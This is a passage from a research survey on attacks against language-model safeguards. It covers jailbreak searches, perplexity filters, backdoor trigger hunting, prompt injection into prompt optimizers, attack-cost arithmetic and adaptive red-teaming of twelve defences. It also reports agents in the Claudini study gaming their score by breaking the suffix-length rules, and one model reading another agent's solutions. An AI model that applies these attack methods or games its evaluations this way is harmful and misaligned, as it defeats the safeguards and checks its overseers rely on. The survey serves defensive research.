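How well a defence performs can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *SecOPD* (2026), a related method, trains a model with more detailed feedback than DPO provides, and reports that an attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The evolutionary attack from *SecPO* succeeded against SecOPD 86.7% of the time. Replacing SecOPD's training injections with the optimized set reduced that to 34.4%.

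### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, so an operator can block many of them without changing the model. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is and rejects anything above a threshold. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%. The success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, fell only from 82% to 81%.

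Attackers can respond by adding fluency to their objective, which raised GCG's success rate against the filter to 14%. Researchers working on controlled generation had already developed tools for this, and COLD-Attack uses them.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a fluency requirement leaves the attacker fewer texts to choose from. If only 100 tokens could follow each token, a 20-token suffix would have 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possibilities instead of about 10⁹⁴. But that count doesn't measure how many of those suffixes work as attacks.

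Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured the effect. Their filter uses counts of token pairs from a trillion tokens of text:

P(next token | current token) = count of the pair / count of the current token.

The perplexity of a window of W tokens is the product of all the 1/P values, raised to the power 1/(W − 1). If "of" follows "cup" half the time and "tea" follows "of" 2% of the time, "cup of tea" has a perplexity of √(2 × 50) = 10. With probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.001, "cup gravel tea" would have a perplexity of 10,000. The filter checks windows of eight tokens, and its threshold of 38,276 lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

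Without adaptation, the filter effectively blocked both GCG and a random search that uses a hand-written template. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to stay below the threshold. The table gives average success rates on ten open models:

| Attack | Without the filter | Adapted to the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, an evolutionary search over readable prompts | 22% | 19% |
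| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

The constraint makes attacks only slightly harder. GCG's results are a better measure of its effect on token search, because the template probably accounts for much of the random search's success. GCG's success rate fell by about a seventh on average, and by a third on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 36% to 24%. Even with the filter, both searches did better on average than PAIR, which is designed to write fluent text.

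The perplexity threshold of 38,000 was lenient enough to allow very strange text. A stricter one would probably hinder attackers more, as suggested by the COLD-Attack experiments, where GCG's success fell sharply with the fluency penalty. It would also reject more legitimate messages, especially those containing code or unusual names.

### Searching for hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained a model to show only when the input contains a secret trigger. A defender who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger using the same formula that Ben-Tov and Sharif use to choose inputs for other tasks. For each suspicious output, a program looks for a short trigger that produces that output when added to many ordinary inputs.

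Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative. If the best two-word trigger for each class moves 12% of reviews into positive, 15% into neutral and 97% into negative, the trigger for negative deserves investigation.

The words that the search finds might reflect a quirk of the training data rather than a planted trigger, as was the case for those that Wallace, Feng and colleagues found in 2019. Comparing the result with results from models from a trusted source can help to tell the two apart, though models trained on the same data may share the quirk.

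Missing a real backdoor is the more serious problem. If the model responds only to one exact sequence of three tokens, a guess with two correct tokens may look no better than a random one, so neither gradients nor scores guide the search. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10¹⁴ three-token sequences. With a chatbot, the defender may also not know which output to look for, and would have to search over prompts and replies together, as ARCA does. Nasr and colleagues count backdoor defences among those that later attacks have repeatedly broken.

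In *Snare* (2026), the developer trains "trap" suffixes into the model to catch an attacker's suffix search. In one test, no adaptive attack succeeded, but the traps would have exposed only a minority of the attackers. Signs of a trap appeared in 24% of the attacks when the model had 100 traps, and in 4% when it had 400.

### Protecting the optimizer's feedback

Prompt optimizers can be attacked too, because anyone who can influence their scores can influence the prompts they write. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* using TextGrad, an optimizer in which a language model revises a prompt in response to feedback. The search started from a one-line system prompt asking GPT-4.1 to be helpful and ran for 50 steps on harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers measured the largest rise at any step, relative to the start, in the success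 rate of 300 other harmful requests.

| What the attacker or operator changes | Rise in success rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful requests only, with a helpfulness score | −2 |
| The same requests, with a correctness score | 18 |
| A harmfulness score in place of the helpfulness score | 48 |
| False scores written into the requests | 23 |
| False scores in 10% of the requests | 10 |
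| False scores, with the proposed defence | 7 |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the optimizer received a helpfulness score, because it responded by writing safety instructions into the prompt. Switching to a correctness score removed much of that protection, even though no one had tampered with the feedback. An operator can therefore make a model less safe by choosing a score that does not measure safety.

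An attacker who controls the scoring service can do much more by presenting harmfulness scores as helpfulness scores. This raised the success rate from 7% to 54%, and a second optimizer gave nearly the same result. The attack with false scores does not require control of the scoring service. It is a prompt injection against the optimizer, which treats text in a user's request as genuine feedback.

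Zhao and colleagues' defence highlights the parts of each request that could contain false feedback, so that the optimizer can tell them from the real score. It reduced the attack's effect on the success rate from a 23-point rise to a 7-point rise without lowering the average helpfulness score. However, they report this result only with the helpfulness score. With the correctness score, the undefended attack raised the success rate by 48 points.

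Highlighting also can't help if the scoring service itself is compromised, because the false score then arrives through the trusted channel. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating when they disagree, but leave testing this to future work. The experiment used only harmful training requests, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a service whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

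## Whether better control makes attacks cheaper

Better search reduces the effort needed to try an attack, while adversarial training, filters and account bans reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Whether a successful attack takes less effort overall depends on the balance between these effects, which is only partly related to progress in steering models.

### The cost of a success

An attacker pays for computing, for queries to the target model, for the time of whoever directs the attack, and for setting it up, which includes writing code and opening accounts. The average cost of a success is

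cost per success = (computing + queries + expert time + F/m) / p.

The first three terms are costs per attempt, F is the set-up cost, m is the number of attempts that share it, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The formula divides by p because an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed.

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and works half the time, so a success costs $20 on average. A new optimizer then halves the cost of an attempt to $5, while a new defence cuts the success rate to 5%. A success now costs $100, five times as much, even though each attempt is cheaper. The optimizer would have to cut the cost of an attempt to $1 to cancel out the defence.

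By the same arithmetic, an attack that succeeds less often per attempt can produce more successes per second if it runs faster. Ciosek and colleagues tested their gradient prediction on attacks that alter a model's embeddings directly and never convert them back to text. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but raised the number of attempts per second from 5.1 to 60.5, so successes per second rose more than sixfold. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this.

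The formula leaves out the risk that failed attempts can expose the attacker. At a success rate of 50%, an attacker fails once on average before succeeding, and at 5%, 19 times. If the provider closes an account after ten failures, an attacker with a 5% success rate has only a 40% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If one request in 20 always works and the others never do, the average is still 5%, but repeating a failed request is useless.

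Set-up costs matter most for a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests. If finding one costs $300 and using it costs almost nothing, each success costs about $30 when the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten uses and about 30 cents when it lasts for a thousand. A developer who patches quickly can therefore raise the cost of attacks even if jailbreaks are no harder to find.

### Borrowed methods and the time they take to spread

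The argument that attacks will become predictably easier starts with three cases of attacks borrowing methods for steering models. GCG (2023) came three years after AutoPrompt (2020), COLD-Attack (2024) came two years after COLD (2022), and published attack uses of GEPA (2025) came one year after it, in 2026. If these shrinking gaps were a trend, attackers would soon be using new steering methods almost as soon as they came out.

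The trend weakens once we add other borrowings, listed here by the year of the attack use:

| Method | Original use | Attack use | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPrompt, 2020 | Studying what models know | GCG, 2023 | 3 |
| PEZ, 2023 | Prompts for images and classification | Comparison with GCG, 2023 | 0 |
| COLD, 2022 | Controlled writing | COLD-Attack, 2024 | 2 |
| OPRO, 2023 | Instructions for tasks | Automated red-teaming, 2025 | 2 |
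| MIPRO, 2024 | Programs with several prompts | Harmful system prompts, 2026 | 2 |
| GEPA, 2025 | Prompts for tasks | Harmful system prompts, 2026 | 1 |

Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the newest methods can only have short gaps. If attackers first use a 2025 algorithm in 2029, a table made in 2026 won't include it. A list of completed borrowings will therefore tend to show shrinking gaps even if attackers aren't adopting methods any faster.

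The dates also depend on what counts as an attack. The original 2025 GEPA paper reversed the method's reward to find prompts that made a model fail at mathematics. If that counts, the gap is zero. AutoPrompt's three-year gap probably had more to do with the targets than the attackers, since there were hardly any safety-trained chatbots to jailbreak in 2020.

A short gap between a method's use for steering text and its use for attacks doesn't guarantee that attacks will take less effort, either. PEZ was tried in jailbreak attacks within a year and did badly. A developer can reasonably assume that attackers will have today's prompt optimizers within a couple of years, but can't tell from the dates how much those optimizers will help them.

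Researchers have adapted attack methods for other uses just as quickly. Within months of GCG's release in 2023, researchers were using it to study harmless prompts, and by 2025 others had adapted it to protect models and to tune classification prompts. Because methods move in both directions, it is hard to tell how much research on helpful prompting has contributed to attacks. Ranking token swaps by their gradients began as an attack technique, and someone might have developed GCG without AutoPrompt.

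Researchers can also be slow to borrow methods even when nothing prevents them. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that several improvements to jailbreak searches have worked against defences but haven't become standard in the benchmarks for testing defences. A defence can then look hard to attack because its testers used old methods.

### Faster programs and cheaper models

A search can become faster without any new idea. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG in their own framework and in a popular existing program, with the same settings, model and graphics card. Over 45 runs, the existing program took 149 minutes on average and theirs took 60. The final losses were about the same, at 0.63 and 0.60. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference in speed to accumulated engineering improvements. For example, the slower program repeatedly emptied the card's memory cache.

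The speedups from better code and better algorithms can multiply. Faster-GCG needs one-eighth as many evaluations as GCG. If a program also ran each evaluation 2.5 times as fast, the search would take one-twentieth of the time. In practice the combined speedup may be smaller, since a search that tests fewer candidates at once may use the graphics card less efficiently. Hu and colleagues report that their combination of ADC and GCG needs two-thirds of GCG's computation and half its running time, so computation and running time needn't fall by the same proportion.

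Computing may be a small part of an attack's cost, though. If a $10 attempt consists of $2 of computing and $8 of expert time, making the search 20 times as fast lowers the total to $8.10, a saving of 19%. The saving is largest for someone who attacks an open-weight model with an automatic method and little supervision.

Cheaper models also help attackers who use one model to write prompts and another to judge the replies. The cost of developing a system with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. This fall also helps providers, who can check every conversation with a second model for less money.

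Most of these speed-ups apply to searches that use gradients. To use them against a closed model, an attacker has to search on an open model and hope the result transfers. The alternative is a method that needs only the closed model's replies, but the provider sets the price of those replies, sees every query and can withhold token probabilities. An improvement in gradient search can therefore greatly reduce the resources needed to attack an open model while leaving those needed to attack a closed one almost unchanged.

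### Measuring controllability

Whether better control helps attackers also depends on what "control" means. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, define it with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. Let x₀ be a piece of fixed text, and let someone place a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce y, assuming that the model always picks its most likely next token. R_k(x₀) is the set of all reachable outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y) if

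Pr( y ∉ R_k(x₀) ) ≤ ε.

For example, if a suitable prompt of ten tokens or fewer exists for 97 of 100 pairs, the model is controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

The experiments used fixed text from Wikipedia and a single token as the target output. The program first used a greedy search to build prompts of one to three tokens. If none worked, it used GCG to look for prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens. The models were Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

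| Target token | Share reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
| --- | --- |
| The real next token in the article | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | Over 85% on all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% on Falcon-7B |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. Among the tokens for which the search found a working prompt, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been. A defence that works only by making an output improbable may therefore fail. But a harmful reply runs to hundreds of tokens, and control over one token doesn't imply control over all of them.

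Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can do. It concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where the vectors for different tokens exchange information. Take the layer's output for the fixed text alone, and let d be the length of the part that points at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part. Each prompt token can contribute at most γ, so no prompt of k tokens can succeed if

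d > kγ.

Suppose d is 3 and γ is 0.4. Seven tokens can cancel at most 2.8, so the output is unreachable. Eight could cancel up to 3.2, so the theorem no longer rules out the output, though it may still be unreachable. The value of γ depends on the fixed text, the size of the embeddings and how far the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. Real models stack many such layers with other operations in between, and nobody can yet use the theorem to certify that a whole model is safe from short prompts.

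The measured shares are lower bounds, so a better optimizer could make the same model look more controllable. ε also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to find a prompt. Two models could have the same ε even if finding a prompt took a minute on one and a week on the other. Bhargava and colleagues list how much computation control requires as an open problem.

Controllability is defined for a particular dataset, so we can measure it separately for the outputs an operator wants and for those the operator forbids. The two measures need not rise together. If the operator's prompts can reach 97% of the wanted outputs, while an outsider's text can reach 2% of the forbidden ones, the model is easy to control but hard to attack.

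Developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages and both outrank text from web pages or tools. Meta-SecAlign was a partial success. It kept nearly all its usefulness and ignored most fixed injections, but not optimized ones. If such training improves, better control will make prompt injection harder.

An instruction hierarchy protects much less against someone entitled to its top place. In the tests of MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA as attack tools, the optimizers wrote the system prompt. A model that follows its system prompt more faithfully could be easier to misuse this way, unless the developer has also trained it to refuse certain requests from everyone.

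### Computing power on both sides

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether attackers or defenders gain when both use more computing power. It tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, where success is easy to define. The main attack used GCG to find a separate ten-token suffix for each text. The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the program attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

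More computation helped both attackers and defenders. Success rates rose smoothly as the attack ran longer. Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. In the spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the original training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

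Howe and colleagues then held the success rate at 2% and asked how much computing the attacker needed for each amount the defender spent. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means

A = c × Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computing, D is the defender's, and c and s are constants for a given model. With s = 1, the attacker would have to match every doubling by the defender. In the spam test, s was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

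For a given amount of adversarial training, attacking larger models required more computing. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less computing than attack, but this extrapolates from models that are small by current standards.

An exponent below 1 may also be less bad for defenders than it sounds, because a developer pays for adversarial training once per model, while the attacker in this experiment paid again for every text. If $100,000 of training raises the cost of each successful attack from $1 to $10, attackers' added costs exceed the developer's spending after about 11,000 successes. A universal suffix would weaken this advantage because attackers could spread its cost over many attacks.

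Adversarial training also protected the models mainly against the kind of attack it used. When the attacker put the trigger near the end of the text but not at the very end, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When the trigger came at the beginning, no model's resistance carried over reliably. Hu and colleagues report a similar result for jailbreaks. Earlier token searches almost never succeeded against R2D2, the model trained on GCG attacks, but ADC succeeded 26.5% of the time. A hardened model can therefore suddenly become easier to attack when someone develops a different method.

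Model size alone is an unreliable defence. When film-review classifiers had no adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In the spam test, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger chat models resisted more consistently, which Howe and colleagues attribute to their safety training.

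### Expert time and dollars per jailbreak

Skilled labour has been a large part of the cost of attacking the best-defended systems. AISI timed its own experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from $17 to over $700.

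The experts spent the 10 minutes on the earlier system finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but they had to invent an attack for the later one. Part of the 40-fold difference is therefore the extra time it takes to discover an attack rather than look one up. The second attack would also take minutes to reuse if someone published it and the developer didn't respond. The comparison covers only two systems, which is too few to predict another 40-fold rise every six months.

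The increase was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies (2025) says that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they describe defences from more than a year ago.

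Across models, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the effort a developer puts into safeguards matters most. This agrees with the classifier experiments, in which increasing model size without adversarial training did not reliably protect against attacks. The difficulty of an attack therefore also depends on company decisions, which are harder to forecast than a trend in computing.

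More recent measurements vary widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models resisted, and the other two could each be jailbroken for under $300. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for one new model and 5.7% for another. If attempts were independent, those rates would mean about 71 and 18 attempts per success.

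These results have changed the mind of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a co-author of the study of attacker and defender computing, who had long been pessimistic about defences. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode about the leaderboard, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. His reasons include monitoring of models' written reasoning and internal states, and the strong results of some systems already in use. These defences can work even if a trigger can still steer the underlying model, because a monitor can block the reply afterwards.

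The expert time needed for a jailbreak could fall again if attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces hours of skilled work with computing and queries, which are getting cheaper, so seven hours probably won't remain the minimum.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If four models could all do what an attacker wants and cost $20,000, $20,000, $300 and $250 to break, the attacker pays $250, and making the first two harder to break doesn't change that. Attackers can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the most capable model therefore protect its newest abilities for a limited time,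 which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

### What forecast the data support

The compute needed for a successful token search on a fixed open-weight model will very probably keep falling, because algorithms, code and hardware are all improving and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The published gains can't be combined into an annual rate because each comes from a different comparison.

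The data don't support a forecast that attacks on the best-defended closed models will get steadily easier. The clearest measured change is a large increase in the expert time an attack takes, found between two systems in one category of misuse. The effort required will more likely rise suddenly when a developer adds a layer of defence and fall suddenly when someone finds a new kind of attack. The gap between the best and worst defended systems will probably stay wide as long as developers invest so unequally in defence.

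No existing figure isolates the effect of better control methods on the cost of attacks. An experiment could measure this by testing an old and a new optimizer on both an old and a new model, with the same requests, budget and judge. Suppose a successful attack on the old model costs $20 with the old optimizer and $10 with the new one, while on the new model it costs $200 and $100. Better search would then have halved the cost, even though better defence raised it tenfold. If the new optimizer came from work on helpful prompts, the halving would be a fair estimate of how much that work helped attackers. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the effect is growing.

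## Red-teaming with these optimizers and deciding what to release

Developers can use the same optimizers as attackers to find weaknesses first. An optimizer can try far more inputs than a person can, but if it finds nothing, the search may have been too weak. Anyone who builds a good attack tool also has to decide how much of it to publish.

### What a search adds to a red team

Internet users have written thousands of jailbreak tactics. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities, far too many to test. An earlier system chose among them at random, while the paper's system learns which ones to try.

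At each trial, a small neural network predicts how likely each of 500 randomly drawn combinations is to succeed and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from its predicted range and picks the combination with the highest score. A language model writes an attack from that combination, a judge scores the target's reply, and the network learns from the result. If one combination has a predicted success rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the second will draw the higher score about a quarter of the time. The search therefore keeps testing combinations whose success rates are uncertain.

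The table gives the share of 10,000 attempts that succeeded, according to a judge model:

| Target model | Random choice | Learned, favouring variety | Learned, favouring success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

A red team usually wants to find many different weaknesses, so the highest success rate isn't always best. On Llama 3 70B, the setting that favoured success produced 4,500 successful attacks from 1,052 different requests, while the setting that favoured variety produced 1,552 from 1,321 requests. Random choice covered 864 requests.

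### What a failed search shows

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so 300 failures with no successes are fairly good evidence that p is below 1%. More generally, n failures with no successes suggest that p is below about 3/n. This bound applies only to the method of producing attempts and the definition of success used in the test, so it doesn't limit how often another optimizer would succeed.

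Recent tests of Anthropic's defences illustrate this. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, a similar attempt had less than about a one in 66,000 chance of finding one. The testers did find jailbreaks that worked on some requests, so the result also depended on what they were looking for. The next month, AISI announced an automated technique that defeated a defence against which people had fully succeeded only once in over 3,700 hours. The hours differ, so the two tests may have covered different versions of the defence, but in either case hours of human testing had been a poor guide to what a new kind of search could do.

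The success rate also depends on the attack budget. Zymet and colleagues' system found a working attack for 93% of HarmBench requests on Llama 3 70B. It had up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 training trials, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacking model change its approach over several rounds, and found a success rate of 0–1% when they counted only its first turn.

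A report that a red team found nothing is hard to interpret unless it also states the optimizer, the budget, the team's access to the model and the definition of success.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An attack that existed before a defence is a weak test of it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks or standard searches with small budgets.

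| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protective text or instructions in the prompt | 3 | At least 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | 4 | 71% for one, 90% to 94% for the others |
| A hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every test for the other |

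The tests used different tasks and base models, so the rows don't rank the defences.

The attack they used most was an evolutionary search inspired partly by GEPA. A language model revised earlier attempts using written feedback, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. In another attack, based on reinforcement learning, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

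Fixed attacks sometimes missed vulnerabilities that the evolutionary search found. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a test for models that use tools, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences added no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini one of them reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47% without making the model less useful. A filter reduced it to 49%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed fell from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, but they did not test this. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

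They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material, because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail against them. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task. The 12 failures are strong evidence against relying on protective prompts, filters or training on known attacks, but they don't show that every design will fail.

To compare people with programs, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares a crowd with a single run of the search, and results varied a lot between runs. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

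In some challenges, the success rate of submissions rounded to 0.0%, yet participants eventually beat every challenge. A low average success rate can therefore make a system look safe even when a determined attacker can break it.

### Agent-tuned attacks as a minimum test

Adapting an attack to each new defence takes expert time. In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues propose giving this work to an AI agent, like those that improved token search in their experiments. They argue that every new defence should have to withstand attacks tuned by such an agent, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. They call this test a minimum because their agents mostly recombined published methods, and better agents may do more. They also ask researchers who propose new attacks to compare them with well-tuned versions of older ones.

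Agent-designed searches reportedly got past an open-weight safety classifier on up to 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

One objection is that these searches need gradients, which attackers on closed services don't have. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a jailbreak is typically a few English sentences. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. So a defence could pass a gradient-based test and still fail against a few ordinary sentences, or fail the test and still protect a closed service fairly well.

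This objection is much weaker for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can compute gradients. It also applies to the type of search, not to the use of an agent, since for a closed service the agent could tune a search that uses only the model's replies.

A more serious problem is that programs can exploit the score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model found that repeating a string many times raised its score, but this only worked because language models tend to copy repeated text, and it revealed nothing about the defence. Agents that write search algorithms can cheat too. After about 95 versions in one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and started new runs from its best earlier suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on new requests.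 In another run, GPT-5.5 read the solutions of an agent working on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop the run and go back to an earlier point.

Even without cheating, an attack with a lower training loss can succeed less often. On the safety classifier, the best existing method reached a training loss of 0.02, while the agent-designed method that succeeded 80% of the time had a loss of 0.13. A tester who chose the attack with the lower loss would have badly underestimated the risk. A credible test therefore needs requests the agent never sees, fixed limits on the search, and people who check both the code and the successful replies.

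Even an accurate score may not measure harm. In the *Claudini* test on Meta-SecAlign, an attack succeeded if it made the model write one harmless word. Such a success shows that an attacker can override the user's instructions, but the possible damage depends on what the model can access, such as email or files.

People can also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes the objection that the prompts were defensive requests to fix bugs and test the repairs. On this view, refusing such requests makes a model worse at protecting software.

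Despite these problems, the proposal is reasonable as a minimum. If an agent breaks a defence with the access a real attacker would have, and people confirm the result, the defence has failed. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence works, especially once developers design defences to pass it. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as targets. An agent that adapts is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of attacks, but people still found attacks that the automated search missed.

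### The case for openness

Ben-Tov and Sharif published TROPT as open-source software, and Panfilov and colleagues released all the attacks their agents discovered. Both teams expect defenders to gain more than attackers.

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that TROPT collects methods that were already public. They say a motivated attacker could rebuild these methods, more easily now that AI can write code, and would need only a rough copy. Researchers have to reproduce a method faithfully before they can compare it with others, so a shared tool saves them more work than it saves attackers. Panfilov and colleagues add that their own methods need gradients and do not make jailbreaks much stronger. They think secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find the same weaknesses anyway. Nasr and colleagues defend publishing their own attacks on the grounds that, without strong public tests, developers may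 deploy defences that only appear to work.

The claim that the methods were already known is only partly right, because TROPT made new combinations possible and the *Claudini* release included new algorithms. Ben-Tov and Sharif also acknowledge that collecting the methods in one place makes attacks easier. They argue that the engineering work involved slows down researchers, so it presumably also stops some less skilled attackers.

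### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what attackers and defenders would each gain from publication. Attackers gain if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, a fix exists, and they can get the fix to everyone who needs it.

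Software flaws often meet the conditions for defence because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in master-key locks that did not meet them. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy except replacing the master-key system, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to most help attackers of middling ability, who can apply a method but couldn't have invented it. Which attackers these are depends on what is published. Highly skilled attackers may need only the idea. Working code helps people who couldn't turn a paper into a program, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

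A single jailbreak of a closed service is fairly similar to a software flaw, because the provider can block it for every user at once. Publishing a search algorithm is riskier, because blocking one suffix doesn't stop the algorithm from finding another, and adaptive testing suggests that no complete fix is available yet. Open-weight models have the same problem as the locks, because attackers can keep using their copies of the old model after the developer releases a safer one.

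Patching can also be slow because nobody at the company is ready to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors' policies for handling vulnerability reports and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publication does little harm because someone else would publish soon or because most of the knowledge is already in the literature. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This directly challenges the case for releasing TROPT, whose methods were public because many earlier teams had each decided to publish.

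Their framework accounts for the chance that attackers will discover a method themselves, which AI agents may be making easier. But the agents in *Claudini* relied heavily on their library of earlier methods. A well-organized collection of code evidently helps an agent build better attacks much faster, whether the agent works for a defender or an attacker.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that for a significant fraction of AI research, publication would make misuse worse. Their main reason was that many harmful uses of AI exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice. That applies less to jailbreaks, which exploit software. Their questions about whether a fix exists and who will receive it are more useful for jailbreaks than their overall conclusion.

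### How researchers release attack tools

Researchers have tried several options between full release and secrecy. Ben-Tov and Sharif told the affected model providers about TROPT and the attacks it enabled before releasing it, and instructed users not to attack deployed systems without permission. AISI describes its publication of the automated jailbreak method as part of responsible disclosure. Advance warning is most useful for a specific weakness that a provider can block. It gives less protection against a general algorithm, though the provider can use the time to test its defences.

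Researchers outside government may have no good way to warn developers about a jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must join a bounty programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and get express consent before publishing anything.

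CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing this way lets developers fix problems before publication, but outsiders can't easily check what the testers found or whether the fixes worked.

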